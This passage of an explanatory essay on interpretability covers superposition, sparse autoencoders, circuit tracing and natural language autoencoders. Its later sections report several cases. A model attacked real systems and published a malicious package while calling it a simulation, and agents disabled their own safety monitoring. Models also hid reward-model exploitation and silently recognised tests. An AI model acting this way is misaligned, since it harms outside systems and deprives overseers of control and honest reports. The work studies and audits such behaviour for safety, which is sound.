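| France | 0.31 | −0.95 |

Multiplying each of the two activations by the matching number in a concept's row and adding the results gives a score that indicates whether the concept is present. If the input contains only a cat, the score is 1 for "cat", 0.31 for "car" and "France", and negative for the other two. A later layer that ignores scores below 0.4 will detect only the cat. But neuron A responds to all five concepts, so anyone who studied it alone would find it baffling.

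The scheme fails if a cat and a contract appear together. The activations add up to 0.19 and 0.59, giving scores of 0.19 for "cat", 0.19 for "contract" and 0.62 for "car", so the later layer would detect a car that isn't there. If each concept appears independently in 1% of inputs, only about one input in a thousand contains two or more of them, so the network can represent three extra concepts while making very few mistakes. If each appeared in half of the inputs, 81% would contain at least two, and the scheme would be useless.

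In *Toy Models of Superposition*, Elhage, Hume and colleagues (2022) trained small networks on artificial data. When features appeared often in the data, a network with room for two stored the two most important of five and dropped the rest. When features appeared rarely, it stored more of them, but they overlapped. *God Help Us, Let's Try To Understand AI Monosemanticity*, an introduction for general readers, describes a similar experiment in which a network with 30 neurons had to store 400 features.

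These experiments show that superposition can happen, but not that it explains a particular polysemantic neuron in a large model. As *superposition is not just neuron polysemanticity* points out, a neuron can respond to unrelated concepts for other reasons. For example, a network with two neurons, A and B, could store "cat" as activations of 1 and 1, and "car" as 1 and −1. Neuron A would fire equally for both concepts, even though there are enough neurons for each concept to have its own.

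### Separating the concepts again

If concepts overlap, researchers need to find the combinations of activations that stand for them. A *sparse autoencoder* is a second, smaller network that they train for this purpose. It turns the activations *x* into a longer list of *features*, *f*, and then tries to rebuild the activations from the features:

f = max(0, W(x − b) + c)

x̂ = Vf + b

Training adjusts W, V, b and c to minimise

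(size of x − x̂)² + λ × (sum of the features)

The first term rewards accurate rebuilding. The second penalises large feature values, which pushes most features to zero on any given input. This is what "sparse" means here. In the five-concept example, activations of 0.31 and 0.95 could come from "car" at a strength of 1, or from "cat" and "contract" at about 1.62 each. Both rebuild the activations exactly, but the feature values add up to 1 in the first case and 3.24 in the second, so the autoencoder learns to use "car".

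That preference can also produce a wrong answer. If the input contains both a cat and a contract, each at a strength of 1, the correct description has a total strength of 2. The same activations also fit "car" at a strength of 0.62, so the autoencoder will return that instead.

In 2023 Anthropic used this method to break a layer of 512 neurons into more than 4,000 features, including ones for DNA sequences, legal language and Hebrew text. An evaluator who didn't know which were which rated the features much easier to interpret than the neurons. By mid-2024, according to Barez and colleagues, researchers were extracting features from models with billions of parameters.

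However, when a sparse autoencoder rebuilds a model's activations, it can lose information that the model uses. Bushnaq (2024), in *Lucius Bushnaq's Shortform*, estimated that inserting one of the best autoencoders of the time into a language model usually made its predictions as poor as those of a model trained with less than a tenth, or even a hundredth, of the computing power. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* includes sparse autoencoders among the methods that have produced plausible explanations of networks with random weights, so a list of readable features is weak evidence about what a network learned in training.

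A developer could instead train a language model that doesn't need separating. *Sparse Transformer* (2026) describes one whose blocks keep only their strongest activations and set the rest to zero. Its neurons mostly have single meanings, and their descriptions score 0.866 on average in an automated test. Making the blocks somewhat wider can make up for the lost accuracy. The paper also uses the model to trace how compression produces neurons with several meanings. This work doesn't help explain models that have already been trained in the ordinary way.

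### Tracing a two-step inference

*Circuit tracing* follows the influence of one part of a model on another for a particular prompt, to explain how the model gets from a question to an answer. Knowing what the features are doesn't explain this. Anthropic's *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (2025) used circuit tracing on prompts such as "the capital of the state containing Dallas is", which the model correctly completed with "Austin". The model might have memorised this answer, or it might have first identified the state as Texas.

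To test whether a model asked for the capital of the state containing Dallas first identifies the state, Anthropic's researchers trained a set of sparse features to imitate the model's blocks of neurons. Then they froze the attention and the other nonlinear parts at their values for this one prompt. This left only addition and multiplication by fixed numbers, so they could easily calculate the influence of one feature on another. They dropped the weak influences and drew a graph of the rest. Features for Dallas activated features for Texas, which combined with features for capitals to produce "Austin". When the researchers replaced the Texas features with ones for California, the model answered "Sacramento", which is good evidence that it used the intermediate step.

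The researchers judged that they got satisfying insight for about a quarter of the prompts they tried. They didn't use a measured score, and the prompts weren't a random sample of what people ask.

The graphs also described a substitute for the model's neurons. Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis*, did without the substitute and looked for circuits made of the original neurons. They tested subject–verb agreement in Llama 3.1 8B, an open model from Meta. After "The secretaries near the cars", for example, the model should prefer "have" to "has". They measured this preference as the difference between the model's scores for the two verbs. To test a circuit, they set everything outside it to its average activation and calculated

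Faithfulness = (preference with the circuit only − preference with nothing) / (preference of the whole model − preference with nothing)

Faithfulness measures how much of the model's preference the circuit reproduces, relative to a baseline in which every neuron is set to its average. If the preference is 5 for the whole model, 1 for the baseline and 4.8 for the circuit alone, then faithfulness is (4.8 − 1)/(5 − 1) = 0.95. The reverse experiment disabled only the circuit, which should remove the preference.

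A circuit of about 200 of the model's almost 460,000 neurons came close to perfect on both tests. Circuits made of autoencoder features were no smaller. Earlier comparisons made neurons look worse partly because they measured the output of a whole block, where the neurons' contributions are mixed together. Measuring the activations directly made the circuits about 100 times smaller.

Arora and colleagues also repeated the Dallas experiment with neurons. Small groups of neurons mapped the city to its state, and changing these groups changed the answer. The sentences in the agreement experiment were short and all built from four templates, so that experiment doesn't show that 200 neurons are enough to explain a paragraph of ordinary prose.

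### The reappraisal of autumn 2026

In an informal essay in October 2026, Cammarata, who now works at the interpretability company Goodfire, proposed as a working hypothesis that superposition had been the wrong explanation. Cammarata first revisited InceptionV1, the image network in which researchers had found the best-known polysemantic neurons. Almost none of the neurons in its last layer were easy to interpret. Cammarata retrained the network with later improvements to its architecture, without changing its size or the training images, and reports that 99–100% of the neurons in that layer are easy to interpret in the retrained version.

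Cammarata trained versions of the improved network across a 300-fold range of sizes. The neurons of the smaller ones covered broader concepts, so that one neuron responded to many kinds of car, where a larger network had a neuron for each kind. Superposition predicts instead that a smaller network should squeeze unrelated concepts together. According to *Media Monitor* (2026), a summary of an article in MIT Technology Review, Cammarata thinks the famous cat-and-car neuron also has a simpler explanation, which is that it responded to a V shape that cats and cars share.

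In language models, a neuron may do one thing when its activation is positive and another when it is negative, so Cammarata counts each sign separately, as a *pole*. In preliminary audits of the open model Qwen3-32B, roughly 90% of poles had one main job, often with smaller related ones. About 7% had two related jobs, and nobody yet understood the remaining 2–4%.

Whether a neuron counts as polysemantic depends on which inputs count as related. Cammarata describes a neuron that first detected the letters "iy", then "diy", and later "do it yourself", which doesn't contain "iy" at all. Someone who had watched the neuron develop would see a single job expanding naturally, but someone who saw only the finished neuron might well call it polysemantic. Cammarata calls this pattern *recursive generalization* and thinks it accounts for most of the neurons that still look polysemantic.

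The percentages also depend on how strong an activation must be to count. For example, a neuron that fires strongly on the Titanic fires weakly on other voyages and on steam engines. Cammarata says that such choices change the share of neurons that respond to only one thing, and warns against relying too heavily on the figure.

Tigges, Kowal and colleagues (2026) followed in November with more systematic tests at Goodfire, reported in *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis*. They used Qwen3.6-35B-A3B, a *mixture-of-experts* model. Each layer of such a model has many blocks of neurons, called experts, and uses only a few of them for any one token. When they switched off the weakest 92.2% of the activations in the chosen experts, the model's *loss* rose by only 2.9%. Loss is higher when the model gives less probability to the token that actually comes next. If the loss started at 2.0, this rise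 would lower the probability the model typically gives to the right token from 13.5% to 12.8%.

Tigges and colleagues then traced which other parts made each neuron fire and which parts used its output, and grouped its firings by the role they played. Most neurons had a single role or one that mattered far more than the others, but some remained polysemantic.

AI agents ran experiments on the neurons and wrote a description of each. The descriptions passed three kinds of test:

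- **Detection.** Another model used a description to decide whether the neuron would fire in a passage, and was right 95% of the time when the alternative was random text.
- **Simulation.** Another model predicted the neuron's strong activations token by token. Putting these predictions in place of the missing neuron recovered 73% of the damage that could be restored. If removing a neuron raised the loss by 0.010, and at most 0.008 of this could be restored, the description would recover about 0.006.
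- **Writing.** Models used the descriptions to write text that made neurons fire more strongly than anything in a collection of 10 billion tokens.

The detection test is the easiest of the three. For a neuron that fires on Colorado, the description "American places" might do well on random text, because random text seldom mentions Colorado. Passages about Utah would be a harder test. High accuracy can also be less useful than it sounds when a neuron rarely fires. Suppose a neuron fires in one passage in a thousand, and its description correctly flags 95% of those passages but wrongly flags 5% of the others. Only about 2% of the flagged passages would be correct. Passing the writing test is more impressive, because a vague description would give a writer little idea of how to beat billions of tokens of real text.

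*Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1* (Shone and Dunlap, 2026), published through Anthropic, examines what a neuron adds to the output as well as what makes it fire. One neuron in Llama 3.1 8B fires on text about the password-cracking program John the Ripper and on text about the Gospel of John. It adds "John" to the output in both cases, so it is not the clear case of polysemanticity that its inputs alone suggest. An automated description based only on what activates the neuron didn't mention John.

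Shone and Dunlap found that a neuron contributed two unrelated concepts at once in about 1% or fewer of the cases they sampled. They also moved neurons' outputs to other layers and found that the outputs kept roughly the same meaning across most of the model. Making the model get a fact wrong usually required changing many neurons, but those neurons generally stood for concepts related to the fact.

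These results don't show that each neuron responds to only one kind of input. The "John" neuron responds to two, so it would count as polysemantic under the older definition. The main change in the newer studies is that they examine what a neuron does instead of what it responds to, which seems more useful for explaining the output.

### What the critics dispute

Cammarata's essay drew enthusiastic reactions, including a claim that it was the most important AI paper of the year. *Media Monitor* also reports three sceptical responses. Chris Potts of Stanford thinks the essay is little more than a hunch and does not make the underlying problems easier. Jacob Hilton of ARC wrote that researchers understand less than 0.01% of the inner workings of the best models, and that the essay gives the public an unrealistic picture. Neel Nanda of Google DeepMind found the work interesting but did not think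 it significantly changed the state of interpretability.

Cammarata has conceded that some people took the claims too far, that the findings are not a full solution, and that it is still unclear how much combinations of neurons matter.

Potts's complaint was fair when the essay appeared, since the essay's main figure for language models came from preliminary audits. It is harder to apply to the November studies because they made predictions that could have failed. Hilton's figure is hard to check without knowing what it is a percentage of. ARC has met its strict standard of explanation only for networks with at most a few dozen parameters. In a model with a trillion parameters, 0.01% would be 100 million parameters, so by ARC's standard Hilton's estimate is, if anything, too high.

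The measurements are also disputed. *LLMs are not already clean, part 1* (inneratom-ai, 2026) points out that the 92.2% figure came from one model and left out its *shared expert*, a block of neurons that the model uses for every token. With the shared expert included, the same rule keeps about 18% of the active neurons instead of 7.8%.

The pseudonymous post also tested 23 open models, allowing the same 2.9% rise in loss each time. Within each family of ordinary models, larger ones needed a smaller share of their neurons. In Google's Gemma 3 family the share fell from 37.9% to 21.5%. But the total number of neurons grew much faster than the share fell:

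| Family | Parameters in smallest and largest model | Neurons needed per token |
|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 | 270 million and 27 billion | 14,000 to 286,000 |
| Qwen3 | 0.6 billion and 14 billion | 31,000 to 187,000 |
| OLMo | 1 billion and 7 billion | 45,000 to 105,000 |
| Granite | 2 billion and 8 billion | 121,000 to 170,000 |

Reading perfect descriptions of all the neurons involved in a single token in the largest Gemma 3 model would take about 159 hours, or four working weeks, at two seconds per neuron. Working out how the neurons combine would take additional time. This estimate doesn't refute Cammarata's 90%, which is about whether each neuron makes sense, a question inneratom-ai plans to study separately.

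The choice of text may matter as much as the choice of model. *Datasets Determine the Difficulty of Interpretability* (testingthewaters, 2026) argues that people wanted interpretability to help them anticipate behaviour in unfamiliar situations, so descriptions of neurons should be tested on unfamiliar text. The post suggests using gibberish, malicious prompts, patterns that a model has to learn from the prompt itself, and the documents that companies use to shape a model's character. It also proposes checking whether a description of the neurons predicts the model's behaviour better than reading the prompt does. A description can identify a "Colorado" neuron in an encyclopedia article and still not help predict how the model will respond to a prompt designed to make it misbehave.

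### Describable parts and explained behaviour

The optimistic figures mostly count parts that somebody can describe. A different measure starts from the model's predictions and asks how many of them a small set of parts explains. Shilov, Fel and colleagues (2026), in *Large-scale Neuron Community Discovery Reveals Neuron-Sparse Behaviors in Language Models*, did this at Goodfire itself, for Llama 3.1 8B. On each of ten million prompts, they estimated every neuron's influence on the predicted token as

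|activation × change in log probability per unit of activation|

They kept the five most influential neurons in each layer and looked for neurons that were selected together much more often than chance would predict. They found thousands of groups of up to 128 neurons, which they called communities, without deciding in advance what the groups should do.

They then tested the groups on ten million new prompts. They measured changes in the model's predictions by *KL divergence*, which is zero if two sets of probabilities are identical and grows as they differ. A group explained a set of layers if it passed three tests:

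1. Switching off the group changed the prediction substantially (a divergence of at least 0.7).
2. Switching off all the other neurons in those layers barely changed it (at most 0.2). Neurons that ranked among the most influential on more than 20% of prompts, which the paper calls "always on", were left running.
3. Switching off the group and the other neurons together changed it substantially. Without this condition, a group could pass the second test simply because the layers didn't matter.

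One group of six neurons, spread over six layers, makes the model choose a word that starts with a vowel after "an". Given "Diagnostic services play an", the model's first choice is "essential", with a probability of 75%. Without the six neurons, it is "crucial". On a sample of 8,000 prompts ending in "an", the median changes were as follows:

| Neurons left on in the six layers | Divergence from the normal prediction |
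|---|---|
| All except the six | 4.99 |
| Only the four "always on" neurons | 3.15 |
| Those four and the six | 0.053 |

There are 86,016 neurons in these layers, and ten of them were enough to keep the prediction almost the same.

The group also shows a weakness in step 4 of the usual procedure. On prompts where the group passed the tests, Shilov and colleagues removed its members one at a time, and the divergence stayed at 0.06 or 0.07 whichever they removed. A researcher who tested only one neuron at a time would have concluded that none of the six mattered. The strongest member alone gave a divergence of 0.68, and adding one partner brought this down to 0.07. Other pairs did nearly as well, so the same behaviour has more than one small explanation, as in the lending network with a duplicate neuron. But in another group, which copies names from earlier in the text, removing a single neuron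 raised the divergence from 0.05 to 7.37.

For 10.3% of the new prompts, at least one group explained the contribution of one or more layers, compared with 3% for randomly assembled groups. A single group explained four or more layers for 8.7% of the prompts, and twelve or more of the model's 32 layers for 3.3%. Most of the groups had routine functions. When a language model sorted them by function, common phrases such as "each other" accounted for 31.3% of the prompts that the sorted groups explained, while retrieval and computation, including arithmetic, accounted for 2.9%.

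The true figure could be higher than 10.3%. Shilov and colleagues examined only the last position in each prompt, so they would miss a group that takes in two numbers at earlier positions and adds them at the end. Their method also assigned each neuron to only one group at a time, although a neuron may work with several.

The figures of 90% of poles and 10% of prompts are consistent. Suppose 90% of a model's neurons have a clear description, and each prediction depends on 20 neurons picked at random. The chance that all 20 have a description is 0.9²⁰, or about 12%. Real predictions depend on far more neurons, though many of these are unimportant or have substitutes, so the calculation can't give the true figure. But it shows that a small share of unexplained neurons can leave most predictions without a full explanation.

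A complete set of descriptions wouldn't be enough either, because a reader also needs to know how the neurons work together. The alternative lending network described at the start had two neurons with plain names, and a reader who knew the names needed only one more fact, that the network lends if either neuron is active. In a language model, the reader would instead need to understand an enormous set of weights between neurons, as well as attention, which most of these studies left running as usual.

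Shilov and colleagues' tests require only that a group of neurons reproduces the prediction, so a group of 128 could pass even if nobody could say what any of its neurons did. For 10.3% of prompts, they have established which neurons matter in some of the layers. They have begun to explain why those neurons produce the predicted token, but only for a few groups.

### What people can do with partly understood neurons

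Engineers may be able to use a few readable neurons without a full account of the model. In *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2*, Shone and Dunlap (2026) chose neurons by what makes them fire and what they add, then used them to detect harmful text. The neurons generally did better than searches for keywords or similar passages. They usually did worse than classifiers trained on labelled examples, but they don't require anyone to collect those examples first. Steering a model's behaviour with neurons' output weights worked about as well as trained methods.

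Researchers have also studied models after "unlearning", training meant to remove dangerous knowledge, in this case about cyberattacks. Comparing these models' neurons with those of the original model suggested that most of the methods tested had hidden the knowledge without removing it. A test of the models' answers alone suggests that the training worked, because they do worse on questions about the subject.

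## Investigations of why released models behaved as they did

Developers sometimes have to explain a single strange behavior in a large model, seen in use or in testing before release, without waiting for a full description of its neurons. They have a record of what the model read and wrote, the model itself, and some imperfect tools. Anthropic has published detailed accounts of several such investigations, including some that used a new method for translating activations into English.

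### From activation to text and back

Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026), in *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, trained language models to describe another model's activations. An activation here is the whole list of numbers that the model holds at one layer after reading one token. A *natural language autoencoder* consists of two models, which both start as copies of the model under study:

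1. The *verbalizer* takes in one activation and writes a few short paragraphs about it.
2. The *reconstructor* reads only those paragraphs and tries to produce the original list of numbers.
3. Training compares the two lists. It adjusts the reconstructor to reduce the difference, and rewards the verbalizer for text that led to a small difference.

If h is the original activation, ĥ the rebuilt one and h̄ the average activation over a large amount of text, the score is

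Variance explained = 1 − (average of ‖h − ĥ‖²) / (average of ‖h − h̄‖²)

Suppose an activation is (0.6, 0.8), the average activation is (0, 0.6), and the reconstructor returns (0.8, 0.6). The squared reconstruction error is 0.2² + 0.2² = 0.08, and the activation's squared distance from the average is 0.6² + 0.2² = 0.40. The score for this activation alone would be 1 − 0.08/0.40 = 0.8. A reconstructor that always returned the average would score 0.

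An untrained verbalizer writes nonsense because it has never received such numbers as input. The researchers therefore had Claude Opus 4.5 summarise many passages, imagining what a language model would be "thinking about" at the end of each. They first trained both models on these summaries, which gave a score of 0.3 to 0.4. The main training then raised the score to between 0.6 and 0.8.

### Why the text can be wrong

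The training rewards text that helps rebuild the activation, whether or not the text is true. The two models could, in principle, develop a private code. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues tested for this by paraphrasing the text, shuffling its points and translating it into French. The score fell only slightly, so most of the useful information seems to be in the ordinary meaning of the words.

False details are a bigger problem. Given a passage about Korean historical records, the verbalizer named a chronicle that the passage didn't mention. Such mistakes can survive training because a related but false detail may still make the reconstruction more accurate. When the researchers deleted claims one at a time, removing a true claim increased the reconstruction error more than removing a false one, and removing a related false claim increased it more than removing an irrelevant one. These differences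 were noisy, and the rate of false claims stayed about the same throughout training. The researchers therefore trust broad themes more than details, and give more weight to claims that recur at neighbouring tokens.

Anyone can check a claim about the passage by reading it, but investigators mostly want to know about the model's unwritten reasoning, and they can't check claims about that this way. The verbalizer is itself a large language model, so it might draw a conclusion from an activation that the original model never reached. Nobody can trace which of the activation's numbers led the verbalizer to write a particular sentence.

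Some evidence suggests that the verbalizer's text describes things the model uses. In one experiment, researchers asked Claude Opus 4.6 for an odd number, but the instructions included a line of code that rewarded even ones. The model almost always gave an even number and never mentioned the reward. The researchers took the verbalizer's text at one token, changed "reward" to "penalty", and rebuilt activations from both versions. When they added the difference to the model's activation at that token, the model gave odd numbers much more often, while a random change had less effect.

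### The audit of Claude Opus 4.6

Early versions of Opus 4.6 sometimes answered English questions in Russian or another language. The verbalizer's text suggested that the model had taken the user for a native Russian speaker well before it wrote any Russian. In one conversation, the text suggested this before the user mentioned vodka, and the model still answered in Russian when the researchers changed "vodka" to "champagne". They suspected that some training data paired questions translated into English with answers left in the original language, and they found such data when they looked for it. This strongly supports their explanation, although retraining the model without the data would test it more directly.

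In another case, the researchers gave the model a rigged tool that returned 492 for a sum whose answer was 491. The model reported 491 without mentioning the discrepancy. The verbalizer's text suggested the model had worked out the answer before using the tool. Circuit tracing supported this and showed that the early answer influenced the output more than the tool's result did. References to deception appeared only at the token where the model gave its answer, so the researchers think the model registered the mismatch but hadn't planned to deceive anyone.

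The audit also looked for signs that the model recognised tests without saying so. In one test, a model has the chance to blackmail a fictional engineer who plans to replace it. Opus 4.6 didn't blackmail the engineer, and in one transcript its written reasoning never mentioned a test. But the verbalizer's text included "this feels like a constructed scenario designed to manipulate me".

To measure how common this was, Fraser-Taliente and colleagues took 50 random tokens from each transcript and had another model check the verbalizer's text for each. They counted a transcript as showing awareness of a test if any of the 50 texts did. Anthropic's *Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026) reports that 26% of problems in a well-known coding benchmark and 16% of transcripts from a test of destructive actions met this criterion, but under 1% of real conversations did. The comparison is important because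 even rare errors add up over 50 texts. If one text in a thousand were wrongly flagged, about 5% of transcripts would be too (1 − 0.999⁵⁰).

Nobody can observe directly whether a model takes a situation for a test, so the researchers checked whether the measure moved in the expected direction:

- **Tests and real use.** The rate was above 5% on 10 of 16 tests, and on seven of those ten the model never wrote that it was being tested. Among 50 transcripts of Anthropic staff using a coding tool, the measure flagged two, and both were conversations about designing tests.
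- **Changing the activations.** The researchers compared activations for a prompt that announced a test with those for a similar prompt that didn't. Adding the difference to the model's activations raised the measure on all six tests they tried, and subtracting it lowered the measure.
- **More realistic prompts.** They rewrote the prompts of eleven tests to look more like real requests. The measure fell or stayed the same on all eleven, though several of the differences could be chance.

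These checks support comparisons between tests, but 26% is still not an estimate of how often the model thinks it is in a test. The measure can also miss awareness. On the blackmail test, it found less awareness than the model stated openly, and even tokens next to an open statement often gave no sign of it. Reading more tokens would help, but the verbalizer generates about 500 tokens for each one it reads, so reading a whole transcript is impractical if it is longer than about ten thousand tokens.

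The checks also do not show whether awareness of a test changed the model's behavior. An activation might record that a prompt looks like a benchmark question without affecting the answer.

### Whether a model believed it was in a simulation

In July 2026 Anthropic disclosed that its models had attacked real computer systems during cybersecurity exercises. The models had been told that they had no internet access, but a configuration mistake had left it open. Anthropic first said that the models had thought these systems were part of the exercise, based on what they had written in their chains of thought. In September it revised this explanation and wrote that it should not have made such strong claims from the models' statements alone.

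In the most worrying incident, Claude Mythos 5 published a malicious software package in a public repository, and fifteen outside systems installed it. The model wrote repeatedly that it was in a simulation. Investigators used four kinds of evidence to examine whether it believed this and whether the belief explained its actions.

Investigators first read the model's chain of thought. The model clearly treated new evidence as a sign of the real internet at only 1% of its actions. When separate copies of the model saw the same evidence one piece at a time, they judged 79% of it to come from real systems. Some of this gap is reasonable, since the instructions had said that there was no internet access, which gave the model a reason to interpret realistic evidence as simulated. The copies were also asked directly whether the evidence was real, while the original model could ignore the question.

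The investigators then paused the transcript at many points and asked the model whether its actions might affect real systems. It often answered yes around the time it chose its plan, but rarely did later. It acknowledged possible harm about twice as often (27% versus 13%) when the investigators described the question as a private note that the operators wouldn't read.

The third method was to edit the transcript and rerun the model from there. Adding signs that the internet was real, just before the model committed to publishing the package, raised the share of runs in which it said the internet was or might be real from about 11% to 88%. But it took actions outside the exercise in about 45% of runs with or without those signs. When a line stated outright that the model was connected to the public internet, it never went ahead by the original route, though in 22% of runs it looked for a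 simulated way to publish the package.

Finally, the investigators used the verbalizer to examine the model's activations. At 234 actions, the model's reasoning described its surroundings as simulated, but at 44 of these (19%) the verbalizer's text suggested that the surroundings were real. In 4% of the model's answers to follow-up questions, the verbalizer's text repeatedly described the model as rationalising, with phrases such as "building a justification for continuing". Anthropic points out that this phrase may only be a harmless description of what the model was writing, which was an argument that it was in a simulation.

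Anthropic concluded that the model's reasoning was biased towards continuing the task and that it acted recklessly. The edited transcripts support this well, because they show that moderate evidence changed what the model wrote but not what it did. The evidence about its beliefs is much weaker. Anthropic says the results from activations are inconclusive on their own and only weakly suggest that the model's statements differed from its internal state. It found no evidence that the model was explicitly aware of misleading anyone. It also searched the training process for the source of the biased reasoning but couldn't identify a single cause.

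In October 2026, OpenAI said it had no satisfying explanation for two cases in which its agents had weakened the company's internal safety monitoring, according to ABC News' *OpenAI says its AI agents disabled their own monitoring* (2026).

### Finding a flaw that somebody planted

A case report can establish what a model did and which changes to its situation would have led it to act differently. It can also suggest a cause for others to confirm, as with the mistranslated training data. But there is no known correct explanation of the Mythos 5 incident to check findings against, so the case can't show how often these methods lead investigators to the right explanation.

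A model's behaviour in a single transcript may also be unusual for that model. In another of Anthropic's incidents, an internal research model recognised the name of a real company and stopped its attack. When investigators replayed the transcript from that point, the model stopped within ten actions in only 5.5% of runs.

Researchers can measure how well a method works by planting a flaw in a model and asking somebody else to find it. For one such *auditing game*, Anthropic trained a version of its small model Claude Haiku 3.5 on documents about an invented Oxford study. The study listed 52 supposed biases of reward models, which score answers during training. Further training taught the model to exploit 47 of these biases and hide its reasons. For example, it put chocolate in recipes because reward models supposedly liked it. To win, the investigator, an AI agent, had to discover that the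 model knew it was exploiting known biases, not just that it added chocolate.

Agents with a natural language autoencoder won 12–15% of the time without access to the training data, compared with less than 3% for agents without one, even with other interpretability tools. In a typical win, the agent got the model to behave oddly, ran the verbalizer on the model's answer, and found text about "known reward model biases".

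This is a clear improvement, but the method still failed at least 85% of the time on a flaw with a definite description in English. The researchers also had help that a real investigator might lack. They read activations from a layer where earlier work had found a feature for reward-model bias, and an autoencoder trained on a later layer didn't reveal the motive. When agents could search data from only the first stage of training, which included the documents about the Oxford study, a simple search was very effective and the autoencoder gave no benefit.

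Suppose a company runs 20 such agents on a real model and each has a 13% chance of finding the true cause. If their results are independent, there is a 94% chance that at least one will, but about 17 of the reports would miss it. In the game, a grader knows which report is right, but the company would have to test each explanation some other way, for instance by editing transcripts or searching the training data.

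### Why two laboratories changed their aims

Investigations like these don't require a complete account of the model, and two leading teams have turned towards such practical work. Nanda, Engels and colleagues at Google DeepMind wrote in December 2025 that progress towards full reverse-engineering, including their own, had disappointed them. Most existing methods struggled with large models that reason at length and take many actions. Models can also compensate when a researcher disables one part, which makes such experiments hard to interpret.

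The team had spent much of 2024 on sparse autoencoders, mainly trying to make them rebuild activations more accurately. It learned little from this, because nobody knew how accurate they had to be to be useful. It learned more from trying to use them. The team had expected classifiers built on sparse features to work better on unfamiliar data, but they mostly didn't. Sparse autoencoders did help researchers find things they hadn't thought to look for. The team now measures progress by *proxy tasks*, tasks on today's models that stand in for a longer-term goal, and tries the simplest methods first.

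Their main example is an earlier audit of Claude Sonnet 4.5, in which the model at first showed no misaligned behaviour on Anthropic's tests. The model had become much better at recognising tests. Anthropic's researchers took the difference in activations between two contrasting prompts and subtracted it from the model's activations as it ran, and the rate of misaligned behaviour rose to about 8%. This suggests that test awareness can affect what a model does, which the measurements on Opus 4.6 didn't settle. But changing activations can have side effects, and the team says it is hard to be sure that test awareness explains the change. Sparse autoencoders did no better than this simple subtraction.

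Nanda gives another reason for the change in *Our Pivot To Pragmatic Interpretability*. If a model put a serious security flaw into monitoring code, it might be confused or malicious, and people probably wouldn't respond properly without a rigorous account of what happened and why. Nanda considers this a tractable problem for interpretability researchers.

Similarly, Anthropic writes that its interpretability team increasingly applies its methods to real models to find out why they behave as they do. The company published natural language autoencoders in May 2026, five months after the DeepMind post, and has used them on Opus 4.6, Claude Mythos Preview and Mythos 5.

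### The case for still pursuing full understanding

Nanda has become pessimistic about the original goal. In the introduction to an interview, Robert Wiblin reports Nanda's view that its most ambitious version is "probably dead". Nanda, Engels and colleagues are more cautious in their post. They call full reverse-engineering one bet among several, can't rule out that it would work with enough time, and don't think everyone should stop pursuing it.

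One reason to keep making that bet is that partial methods are much better at finding a problem than at ruling one out. If the verbalizer's text never mentions deception, the model may not be deceiving anyone, or the verbalizer may have missed it. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues raise the possibility that some information in activations can't be put into words. For instance, a model might be unable to describe a hidden trigger that other methods could detect. Only a much more complete account of a model could justify saying that it has no such problem.

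Proxy tasks can also mislead. Nanda, Engels and colleagues give the example of a lie detector that recognises only open admissions such as "I should lie now". It would do very well on a benchmark full of such admissions but fail on a model that lied without them. A researcher who understood how the model produced a lie would be more likely to notice this weakness.

Another argument is that basic research often becomes useful in ways nobody could have planned. Newton could hardly have justified the laws of motion by listing their applications over the next ten years. Nanda, Engels and colleagues reply that research progresses faster with regular feedback, even if its goal is decades away. They count predicting the effect of changing part of a network as a proxy task, so their approach leaves room for some basic research. It gives less support to work that may not produce a testable prediction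 for years. Full understanding of a large model might need a lot of such work, given that ARC is still trying to explain a network with 432 parameters.

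## Why a system of several parts is harder to understand than its parts

Even a complete explanation of one large model might not account for a decision that several models and programs make together. Suppose the lender now relies on two teams. One maintains a risk model, which scores applicants from 0 to 1, with higher scores for safer borrowers. The other maintains an index of income, also from 0 to 1. A short program approves the loan if

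(0.6 × risk score) + (0.4 × income index) > 0.5

An applicant with a risk score of 0.7 and an income index of 0.4 has a total of 0.42 + 0.16 = 0.58, so the lender approves the loan. Then the risk team notices that only half of the people who score 0.7 repay. It recalibrates the model, and this applicant's score becomes 0.5. The total falls to 0.30 + 0.16 = 0.46 and the lender rejects it, although nothing about the applicant has changed.

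Each team's documentation is correct. A score of 0.5 now means a 50% chance of repayment, and 0.4 is the right income index. Neither document explains the refusal, which happened because somebody chose the cutoff of 0.5 to suit the old, inflated scores. If the recalibration lowered every score by 0.2, every total fell by 0.12, and a cutoff of 0.38 would have kept all the decisions the same. Nobody decided that the lender should be stricter, though perhaps it should be.

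With a risk score of 0.5, the applicant needs an income index above 0.5 to get the loan. Before the recalibration, an index above 0.2 was enough. The lender could truthfully write to her that a higher income would have got her the loan, and could easily leave out that the recalibration raised the threshold.

### How a change in one part spreads

In *Hidden Technical Debt in Machine Learning Systems* (2015), Sculley, Holt and colleagues draw on their experience as engineers at Google to describe several ways a system can become harder to understand than its parts. They don't measure how common each is.

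"Hidden Technical Debt in Machine Learning Systems" calls the general problem *entanglement* and sums it up as "Changing Anything Changes Everything". If one input to a model changes, retraining may alter the weights on all the others. If the lender refitted its formula after the risk model was recalibrated, the weight on income would probably change too.

Improving one part of a system can make the whole system worse. Suppose three models vote on each of 100 applicants. Each model is wrong about 20 of them, but no two models are wrong about the same applicant, so the majority is always right. A team then replaces the first model with one that is wrong about only 10 applicants, but the second model is also wrong about those 10. The majority is now wrong about them too.

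A *correction cascade* begins when a team adjusts the output of another team's model instead of building its own. Suppose the risk model scores self-employed people 0.1 too high, and the mortgage team subtracts 0.1 from their scores. When the risk team fixes the error, self-employed mortgage applicants score 0.1 too low. When several corrections build on one another, improving any single model may make the overall results worse, so engineers may leave known errors unfixed.

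The risk team can warn the mortgage team only if it knows about the correction, and models often have *undeclared consumers*, which are other systems that use a model's output without its owners' knowledge. For example, a debt collection program might read the risk scores from a log file. Engineers have standard tools for listing which programs depend on a piece of code, but according to Sculley and colleagues, such tools are much rarer for data. Two systems can also affect each other without exchanging data. If one program chooses the products on a web page and another chooses the reviews, a change to either alters what people click on, and therefore the data that both learn from.

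Sculley and colleagues estimate that a mature machine learning system may be at least 95% *glue code*, which moves data into and out of the packages that do the learning. Old experiments also stay in the code as branches that nobody expects to run. Knight Capital, a trading firm, lost $465 million in 45 minutes, apparently because of one such branch. Even a perfect explanation of the firm's models would not have helped find the cause.

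### Climate models assembled over decades

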